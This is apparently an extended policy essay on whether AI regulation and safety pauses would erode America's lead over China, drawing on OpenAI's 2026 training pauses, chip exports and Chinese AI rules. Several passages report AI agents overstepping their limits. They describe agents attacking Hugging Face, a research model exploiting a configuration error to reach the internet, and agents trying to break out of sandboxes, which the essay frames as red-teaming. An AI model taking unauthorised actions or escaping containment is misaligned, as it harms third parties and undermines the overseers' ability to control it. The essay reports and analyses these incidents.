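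In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company's wish that the law "be amended to expand safeguards". A company that had lost weeks to the law would be unlikely to ask for more of it. However, OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face incident and needed to repair its reputation, and a stricter law would also bind its competitors. The request is decent evidence that SB 53 places little burden on OpenAI, but it doesn't show that a stricter version would also be easy to comply with.

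Some people who are usually wary of regulation also accept disclosure rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point." CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around making companies write and publish safety plans, so the patchwork of rules is less of a problem for disclosure than for hiring tools.

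The burden on companies may still grow. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that California is still settling the details of its law, including which companies it covers, how detailed their plans must be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also predicts that California will need more testing and assessment, and more information about serious incidents.

### What OpenAI's pauses cost

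The best direct evidence about delay comes from two occasions in 2026 when OpenAI stopped some of its own training, though no law required it to.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI cut off its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet, then checked each piece of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for caution, early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. The company wrote that the new security had brought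 "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Experts estimate that the computing used to investigate the attack cost $4 million to $15 million (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that OpenAI had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter (Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). That implies spending of $19 billion, or about $1.5 billion a week, at which rate OpenAI spends $15 million in less than two hours. By the formula, $15 million is equivalent to a delay of about three hours for a $25 billion training run. But OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and its largest run for longer.

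Krishnan is clearly right on this point, because an estimate based on the investigators' bill would have left out almost the whole delay. Alexander's 1% also allows for little time at a standstill, since his $250 million is a little more than one day of OpenAI's spending.

It is harder to tell how much later OpenAI's models will arrive. Liu reports that Altman said the next model was still coming soon and the pause would affect later releases. According to Yang's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, executives gave no estimate of the delay, and Mia Glaese, who works on safety and alignment at OpenAI, said things were far from back to normal. Smaller training runs continued, which limits the delay, but OpenAI also moved many researchers and a lot of compute to alignment and monitoring. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a safety pause from a delay caused by a disappointing training run, and some Chinese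 commenters whom Liu quotes suspected that the first could become a convenient excuse for the second.

The second stop was shorter. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026) dates the suspension to 25 September and notes that the company released a new model four days later. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software relies on.

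Together the two pauses stopped some of OpenAI's most important work for about 20 days, more than four times the delay that Alexander's 2% would cause, so a rule that prevented them could have saved time. SB 53 had been in force for months and didn't prevent them, but a rule about monitoring might have done better. Yang reports that OpenAI already had tools that could detect what a model intended to do, but hadn't applied them to the evaluation that went wrong because it had underestimated the system.

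OpenAI now monitors capable models when they use tools during reinforcement learning and evaluations, which adds roughly 20% to the compute used to run them. If the monitored work made up half of the compute that goes into a new model, monitoring would add 10% to the total and delay the model by about three weeks. If it made up all of it, the delay would be about six weeks. Serious safeguards can evidently add much more than the 1% or 2% that Alexander expects from legislation. But OpenAI already does this monitoring, so a law requiring it would slow only the companies that don't.

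The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said at the time it didn't need to slow down. America's lead over China depends on its best models, whichever company makes them, so a pause at OpenAI needn't shorten it while Anthropic carries on, but a law that stopped both companies would.

### Rules that cause delay on purpose

If a government can block a release, companies have to wait for its decision as well as pay for tests. The wait wouldn't necessarily grow from one model to the next, but it might be long if the agency had too few staff. Estimates of testing costs wouldn't include this delay.

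Pacing rules, pauses and bans are meant to slow AI development, so none of the low estimates apply to them. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a way to limit the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. Their first requirement is that the limit "should substantially decrease the rate of AI progress", and a pacing rule that delayed companies by five days would not meet it. They would also rather restrict some harmless work than let companies escape the limit by relabeling research, so the rule would probably slow some work unintentionally.

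A rule that halves the speed of progress for two years delays a company by one year. A complete halt for six months delays it by about six months, or somewhat less if researchers keep finding better methods during the halt. Halving the compute for each training run sets a company back by about five months, because training compute doubles about every five months. If the law permanently capped the size of training runs, a company would fall further behind where it would have been without the cap every month.

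Some proposals set no fixed length for the delay. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that companies adopt common limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The delay might last for years if nobody can solve the problem, but would be zero if the safety work is finished in time. One measure he would use is pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on behalf of Anthropic but points out that this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. Companies could therefore keep improving their models through reinforcement learning while staying within the limit, so they would slow down less than the limit suggests.

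Better data may be coming. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute and how much of its research AI now does. Anthropic expects these figures to change if companies agree on a pace of development. If several companies published the same figures, outsiders could see whether an agreement was slowing them down.

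The Sanders-Casar bill would cause the longest delay, because its ban on superintelligence has no end date. Alexander's 1% figure therefore can't answer the race objection to the bill. He doesn't use it to defend a pause, and instead says that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one, which would stop China as well.

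## How large the American lead is and what changes it

A five-day delay would be serious for a country two weeks ahead but trivial for one two years ahead. Most estimates put the American lead in 2026 at three to seven months, which is consistent with the three to six months Bessent gave in April. But the lead varies by ability, and nobody outside the companies can see their best models.

### How people measure the gap

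Nearly every estimate of the American lead compares open-weight models with closed ones, both of which outsiders can test. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the comparison is a rough stand-in for the gap between the two countries.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high on an index combining many tests. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

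How far China lags depends on the day you measure it. When Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. It has grown by a day every day since, and it will drop when a better Chinese model appears. An average is steadier. Epoch AI found in May that the lag since January had averaged four months, or 8 points on its own index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

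Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, gets a similar figure by a different method in *The state of open source AI* (2026). It uses METR's data on the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. For closed models the length doubles every 5.5 months, so at any moment they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. But Mozilla also finds that the length doubles every 3.9 months for open models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

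The gap is wider in cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the best open-weight model for hacking in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and it was six to seven months behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports separate tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, puts two slightly older Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A model this far behind can still do harm. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

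These figures may understate how far behind open models are, because a developer can tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, which covers 17 tests, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. If the same problem affects Raschka's index, the real gap is several months longer than he calculates.

Scores can also make a gap look smaller than it is. On a composite of four tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, China's DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, close to the 95.5 scored by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier.

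None of these methods covers unreleased models, so the true lead could be longer or shorter than the public one. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), writes that AI companies have internal models more powerful than the public ones. Anthropic thinks that Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models closed, so a comparison based on open weights may miss those too.

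A safety test that delayed an American release by a month would shorten the lead Raschka measures by a month, but it might not shorten the real lead at all.

### What the chips are worth

America's clearest advantage is in compute. In 2025, Scott Alexander estimated in Astral Codex Ten that the United States had about ten times as much compute as China, which he thought put it one to two years ahead. He also cited the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which projected how much compute each country would add in 2026.

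Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so each ratio converts to ln(ratio) ÷ ln(5) years of growth at that rate.

| Scenario for 2026 | New American compute as a multiple of China's | Equivalent in time |
|---|---|---|
| No smuggling | 31 | 26 months |
| Smuggling at the usual rate | 10 | 17 months |
| America sells China its best chips | About 2 | 5 months |

On these figures, selling China the best chips would shorten America's lead by about a year, roughly seventy times as much as a rule that caused a five-day delay. The think tank also described a scenario in which very large sales let China add more compute than America did.

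Trump has since decided to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, which moves American policy part of the way towards the bottom row. That row probably overstates the damage, because the H200 is older than Nvidia's best chips and the effect depends on how many reach China.

Smuggling has continued too. Anthropic's *2028* reports that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. It also cites a Financial Times finding that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This is a gap in the law, because export controls cover the sale of a chip but not its use from abroad. According to Alexander, the agency that polices chip smuggling has about $50 million a year for this work, which experts told him was too little.

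China can't yet make up the difference with its own chips. According to an analysis cited by Anthropic, Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic isn't a neutral source, but executives at Chinese AI companies also say the chip shortage is one of their main problems.

So far neither the new sales nor the growing gap in production has had an obvious effect on how far Chinese models trail American ones. Epoch AI put the average lag at around three months in October 2025, and Raschka's figure in December 2026 was also about three months. If compute alone determined the lead, a tenfold advantage would have put America about 17 months ahead, so something else must be closing most of the gap.

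### Better algorithms

This is partly because compute matters less than it used to for the final training run. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is below California's threshold for a frontier model. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that better training methods could make a model more capable with the same compute or less.

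In Kaplan's data, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Reinforcement learning can explain gains like these.

A Chinese company with a tenth of the compute could still complete a training run of 10^26 operations if it knew the right methods. But discovering those methods also takes chips, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. America's extra chips therefore help it make more discoveries, which supports the case for export controls. How long those discoveries keep America ahead depends on how quickly they reach China.

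### What self-improvement does to a short lead

If AI is now making many of the discoveries, a lead of a few months could grow quickly. The best evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration.

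The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's capability index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted was open to several interpretations.

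Critics accept that Anthropic sped up but doubt that AI was the main cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that when researchers become more productive, their employer has reason to buy more compute to test their ideas. Some of the acceleration that METR credits to AI therefore comes from the extra chips. After he allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

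The blogger nostalgebraist has a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's rate of progress doubled once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled once, in late 2025. Anthropic may just have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. If he is right, the acceleration is a one-time increase that won't keep compounding.

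The dispute matters because acceleration can widen a lead. Suppose China is three months behind when American progress doubles in speed, and China continues at the old pace. A year later, China will be nine months of progress past the point where American companies were when they sped up. American companies will have got that far in four and a half months, so China will be seven and a half months behind, and the lead will keep growing.

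Tadepalli's argument also suggests that chips would matter more if AI did all the research. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, so a country with equally good researchers and a tenth of the compute would progress about 2.8 times more slowly. If AI did all the research, the labour would run on chips as well, so a country with a tenth of the chips would have a tenth of both inputs and would progress ten times more slowly. The model is simple and nobody has tested it on China, but it supports Anthropic's claim that a lead in compute can turn into a lasting lead in AI. It also makes selling advanced chips look even worse compared with a short delay.

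Acceleration also means that a delay loses more progress. At double speed, a six-month pause loses progress that used to take a year. And the calculation that the lead will grow assumes that China doesn't speed up, but it probably would if it copies much of what American companies do.

### How China copies

Distillation is the most direct method, and it can be hard to spot. Anthropic traced 16 million exchanges to three Chinese companies, but these averaged fewer than 700 per account, so each account could have looked like an ordinary busy customer.

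An American model's answers are valuable to these companies because good training data is hard to produce. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. The experiment covered pretraining at a tiny fraction of the scale of a frontier model. Still, the result fits a former ByteDance researcher's claim, reported by Anthropic, that Chinese companies use distillation to avoid building their own data pipelines.

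A company that copies a model through distillation still needs a good deal of compute, and it can't query models that only their developer can use. Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader's public models but is unlikely to take it much further.

Sometimes knowing that a method works is enough for a competitor to reproduce it. This may have happened when DeepSeek followed OpenAI's o1 with its own reasoning model, R1, which was 130 days behind o1 by Raschka's method. But a copied method may be less useful to the country with fewer chips. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones.

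Theft of a model's weights would be worse, because the thief would have an unreleased American model immediately, without the months of work it takes to imitate one. The thief would still need chips to run the model and might not know how to train its successor. Safety rules could help prevent such theft. Alexander notes that SB 53 makes companies disclose how they protect unreleased weights, and he calls it the strictest AI cybersecurity regulation on the books.

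### Does slowing the leader slow the follower?

If Chinese companies depend on copying, an American slowdown should slow them too. No country leading in AI has stopped developing it, but the acceleration of the past year offers a partial test. If American progress had doubled in speed and China's hadn't changed, the lag should have grown from three months to seven and a half months. Even with METR's lower figure for all developers, a 1.4-fold speedup, it should have reached about five and a half months. The public measures instead put the general lag at three to four months, and AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed, so Chinese companies evidently sped up too.

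Copying would explain this, but so would other things. Reasoning models may have helped Chinese companies as much as American ones, and Chinese researchers also use AI in their work. Anthropic says Chinese companies use American models for their research, in which case progress in China would depend on those models even without distillation. The test is also imperfect because METR's estimate includes unreleased models, while the measures of the gap don't. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress hadn't accelerated, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos.

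Arbel and Tokson's examples of chip-making machines and stealth aircraft show that some leads last for decades. China still has no access to the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips using extreme ultraviolet light. If the makers of these machines stopped improving them for a year, China would hardly slow down, because it is still working on problems the makers solved long ago.

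AI models are easier to copy than these machines. American AI companies sell answers from their best models to the public, and competitors can use those answers to help build their own. A model is also a file that someone can copy in full, while building a lithography machine takes specialised suppliers and unwritten skills.

When American AI is hard to copy, an American delay wouldn't slow China much, but the lead is usually long enough to absorb it. When copying is easy, the lead is short, but more of the delay passes on to China. This pattern somewhat helps the supporters of rules, but it doesn't always hold, because a follower can also be close behind through its own ability. Anthropic itself credits China's AI companies with world-class talent, and such researchers wouldn't stop work because Americans had.

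### A three-month lead

The new lead can be calculated from these estimates as the old lead minus the American delay, plus whatever part of that delay is passed on to China. The table is based on an old lead of three months, or 91 days, and no gain from better security.

| American delay | None passed on to China | Half passed on | All passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that costs five days | 86 days | 88½ days | 91 days |
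| A six-month American pause | −3 months, so China leads | 0, so the countries are level | +3 months |

The five-day rule takes at most about 5% off the lead in any column, far less than the differences between the measures of the lead. A rule that also made American models harder to copy could easily recover the five days. Someone who opposes a disclosure law because of China therefore has to argue that it would cause a much longer delay than its supporters expect, or that it would lead to stricter rules.

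If the United States pauses alone, the result depends mainly on what share of the delay is passed on to China. At least half would have to be passed on for America to avoid falling behind. Keeping a two-month lead would require five-sixths, which is a lot to expect from copying alone. The size of the lead also matters, but less. With the lead of about six months that Epoch AI finds in cybersecurity, America would end a six-month pause roughly level even if China didn't slow down at all.

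Even the right-hand column is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose China only copies American models, always three months later. When America stops, China still has three months of American results to work through, so it draws level halfway through the pause. It then has nothing new to copy until America starts again. The lead eventually returns to three months, but for a while the two countries have equally good models, which a military planner might find unacceptable. Raschka's method would miss this because it counts the days since an American model first reached China's level, so the lag would appear to grow to six months while the countries were level.

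Nobody has measured how much of an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies because they copy American models. Evidence from the past year suggests the share is well above zero, but can't show whether it is more than half. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are weak evidence, because they lasted about 20 days in total and Chinese companies could still learn from Anthropic and Google. If China agreed to pause too and kept its word, the share would be close to 100% whether or not its companies copied anything.

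## How China regulates AI, whether it is racing, and what its lead would mean

Whether China would agree to pause depends on what its leaders want from AI. The Chinese government has regulated AI companies since 2022, and it can keep a chatbot from the public until officials approve it. Yet people who make the race objection mostly assume that China's leaders want to win and won't let safety get in the way. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*, an essay from spring 2023, quotes a Microsoft executive who didn't believe "for a moment" that Chinese institutions would slow down because Americans had.

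### What Chinese developers have to do

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also censors the internet, enforces most of the rules. Companies have four main duties:

- **Registering algorithms.** Since March 2022 companies have had to file details of recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion. Rules from January 2023 extended this to software that generates realistic images, voices and text.
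- **Assessment before release.** Since August 2023 a company that wants to offer a generative AI service of this kind to the Chinese public has had to assess its security and register the model first.
- **Controlling content.** Models must uphold "core socialist values" and must not, for example, call for the overthrow of the state.
- **Labelling.** Since September 2025 AI-generated content has needed a hidden label in the file and, in many cases, a visible one.

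A technical standard from February 2024 gives an idea of what the assessment involves. It lists 31 risks, starting with threats to socialist values and including discrimination and violations of commercial secrets and personal rights. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it shouldn't answer. It must also answer at least 95% of another set, many of them about Chinese history and politics, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every question about China.

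Very little of this is safety regulation in the sense of California's SB 53. The standard tells companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no test for any of these. A model can be well censored and still be dangerous. DeepSeek's chatbot reliably avoids discussing the Tiananmen Square protests, but in September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tried a common trick for getting round safeguards on the company's most secure model. The model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. The testers work for a government that wants American AI to win, and the models are now old, but the gap is very large.

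China's work on the dangers of frontier AI has mostly been voluntary. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, covers the loss of human control. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework with "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions. Concordia AI also found, in its 2025 report *State of AI Safety in China*, that the number of Chinese research papers on frontier safety had more than doubled in a year, which is a good sign, although research doesn't oblige any company to hold back a model.

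In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. The controls mainly govern who gets Chinese technology, though the ministry also said they were meant to prevent misuse. They could slow the spread of Chinese models abroad, which matters for the race over standards and markets, but they wouldn't slow the training of better models.

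### Whether the rules slowed Chinese companies

When Beijing published its draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, some Americans took them as proof that China wasn't racing. Nonzero cites the columnist Ezra Klein, who thought the rules were "much more restrictive" than anything America or Europe was considering, but suggests that the government might want to control AI research centrally rather than slow it down. Central control tends to slow research anyway.

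The final rules, published that July, were much softer. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, had pointed out in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) that the draft required training data and outputs to be true and accurate, a standard that a language model could hardly meet. The final version only required companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempted research and any model that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public.

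The rules can therefore delay a release, but a company can keep training its models in the meantime. Baidu, the Chinese search company, opened its chatbot Ernie to invited users on 16 March 2023 and to everyone on 31 August, two weeks after the rules took effect. Baidu may have spent some of those five and a half months improving the product. The Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that officials questioned the models directly and that approval could take months.

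Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023) that Americans could regulate AI without losing to China, partly because Chinese companies were well behind and faced strict rules of their own. Those rules have not kept Chinese companies far behind. China's regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, and the best Chinese models are now only a few months behind the best American ones.

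But this is also a problem for the race objection. While they were catching up, Chinese companies had to pass a compulsory assessment before releasing a chatbot to the public at home, much like the approval requirement that Altman had called disastrous for American leadership. The comparison isn't exact, because companies that are behind can copy the leader while they wait, and no one knows how far Chinese companies would have got without the rules. Still, a country can evidently gain ground while making its companies wait for approval.

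*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), by Scott Singer and Sheehan, describes a pattern behind the loosening. China's leaders tighten control when they feel confident about technology and the economy, as they did with the internet companies from 2020 to 2022, and relax it when they feel weak or behind, as they did after ChatGPT appeared. If the pattern holds, China is least likely to restrain its companies when America seems to be pulling ahead, so a longer American lead might make Chinese developers less careful. Success at home could lead the government to tighten control again.

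### What Beijing seems to want

The best evidence that China isn't racing towards superintelligence is its main AI policy, the "AI Plus" plan, whose targets are for using AI. The plan, issued in August 2025 by the State Council, China's cabinet, calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of a set of key sectors by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In April 2025, Xi Jinping had told a meeting of the party leadership that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications.

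This would be a sensible way to compete if Ding is right about how technology makes countries powerful. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the countries that gained most from technologies like electricity were those that spread them most widely through their economies, not always those that invented them. A government that believed this would be content to copy the best models a few months late and would put its effort into getting AI used in factories and hospitals.

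China's chip purchases also suggest that it is preparing for a long contest rather than a short one. A country that believed the race would end in a year or two would presumably buy every good chip it could get. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that there had been a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the best chip that American rules let it buy, because the Chinese were trying to build their own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Individual Chinese companies may be in more of a hurry, since they smuggle chips and rent them abroad.

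China also invests less in AI than the United States. Private investment in 2025 came to about $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China. Adding $56 billion, a high estimate of Chinese government spending, brings China's total to only about a quarter of the American private figure. These figures leave out much of what large companies spend from their own revenue, so the real difference is probably smaller. Chinese courts have also ruled that companies can't dismiss workers simply because AI can do their jobs. The rulings weaken one of the main reasons for a business to buy AI, and the government has publicised them, which suggests that speed isn't its only priority.

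Other evidence suggests that China is racing. Since 2017 it has officially aimed to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean merely "general-purpose AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work. Company leaders have been clearer. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company was aiming at AGI and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, described superintelligence as the ultimate goal. The state set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in January 2025, though that is small by the standards of the American companies.

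Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They also note that in 2024 an official American commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. A Chinese strategist relying on published documents could easily decide that the Americans were the ones racing.

China's aims could change quickly, though, as Rohit Krishnan warned in his reply to Scott Alexander. China could use the same engineers, data centres and power stations to pursue superintelligence, so it wouldn't have to start from nothing. The party can also reverse its policies fast, as it did in December 2022, when it abandoned most of its zero-Covid policy within weeks after defending it for almost three years. A visible breakthrough in self-improving AI at an American company might change its mind about superintelligence.

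This warning matters most for rules that would take years to bring benefits. A disclosure law is so light a burden that America could keep it even if China began racing. A long pause by America alone would be much riskier, because its success would depend on Chinese leaders keeping their present priorities despite having a chance to take the lead.

### What China made of the slowdown call

Beijing's reaction to the September 2026 debate was hostile to the American proposals but not to cooperation. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder global AI rules. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher quoted by Qi, thought Americans assume that others "will do to them what they would do to others", but added that no country could handle AI's challenges alone.

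Xin Qiang of Fudan University gave a more useful reason for distrust, saying that AI rules must not become a way to lock in existing advantages or hold back other countries (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). If both countries slowed down equally, America would stay ahead. Amodei's plan offered China even less, since it would limit how much democratic countries slowed down, to preserve their lead, and would also tighten chip controls. China made a similar argument about nuclear weapons when it refused the first Trump administration's invitation to join arms control talks with Russia, saying that its arsenal was far smaller than the American and Russian ones.

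So the claim that China would not slow down is probably right about a one-sided American pause and about Amodei's terms. It is much less certain about an agreement that gave China something it wanted, such as access to chips, because neither government seems to have publicly offered one. Under such an agreement, each government would also need a way to check that the other was complying.

### What the talks have produced

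When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese commentators thought the US wanted talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, especially after China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July.

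On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other about serious AI incidents (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The discussion didn't cover American chip controls. China's commerce ministry counted that round of trade talks as the first AI dialogue.

Xi then made a three-day state visit to Washington. He said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The two sides agreed to set up the warning channel and hold another dialogue in November. The White House also announced that both would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. But nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough for a warning, as Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue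 amid AI tensions* (2026). In mid-November the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Such a channel would not slow down either country, but it could still be useful. If several hundred AI agents broke out of an American company and attacked Chinese computers, Chinese officials might think the US government was attacking them, and a quick message could prevent a dangerous mistake.

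Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. This is probably the most concrete of the "joint guardrails" Trump mentioned. It goes further than the agreement Xi made with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise is also easy to make, because generals in both countries have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons.

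Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad. AsiaOne reports that Bessent saw no conflict between cooperating on military AI and keeping the American lead. No public account of the November dialogue seems to have appeared by early December. Trump and Xi were due to meet again later that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

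Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult. Her view fits the record so far, since the agreements between the two countries have not slowed AI development in either.

### How bad a Chinese lead would be

The strongest evidence for fearing a Chinese lead is what China has already done with weaker AI. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese local governments' purchases of facial recognition systems. After local unrest, officials bought more of these systems, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts also became more innovative, including in products for ordinary customers. Repression and progress in AI therefore helped each other, which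 is evidence against the hope that an authoritarian state will eventually have to choose between them.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, particularly in years of unrest, and that the purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of their institutions. These countries didn't favour American AI in the same way. The study can't prove that the technology caused the decline, because a government that wants cameras to control protesters is probably becoming more repressive anyway. But if China had the world's best AI, it would have much more powerful tools to sell, and buyers would have fewer alternatives.

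China could lead in AI without ruling the world. Nonzero examines how China might defeat America and finds most of the scenarios implausible. China is very unlikely to invade, and it has little reason to ruin a large customer. Nonzero argues that America is more likely to lose by spreading AI so quickly that its own society falls apart while China's stays stable. The 2023 essay doesn't cover AI that could disarm an opponent, but it is a good reply to people who think any Chinese lead would mean conquest.

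Others doubt that an American victory would be much better than a Chinese one, since it could enable the kind of coup that Davidson and his co-authors describe. In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Gallup finds that more people around the world disapprove than approve of American leadership, and the same is true of Chinese leadership. A person in Brazil or Kenya might reasonably want neither country to win.

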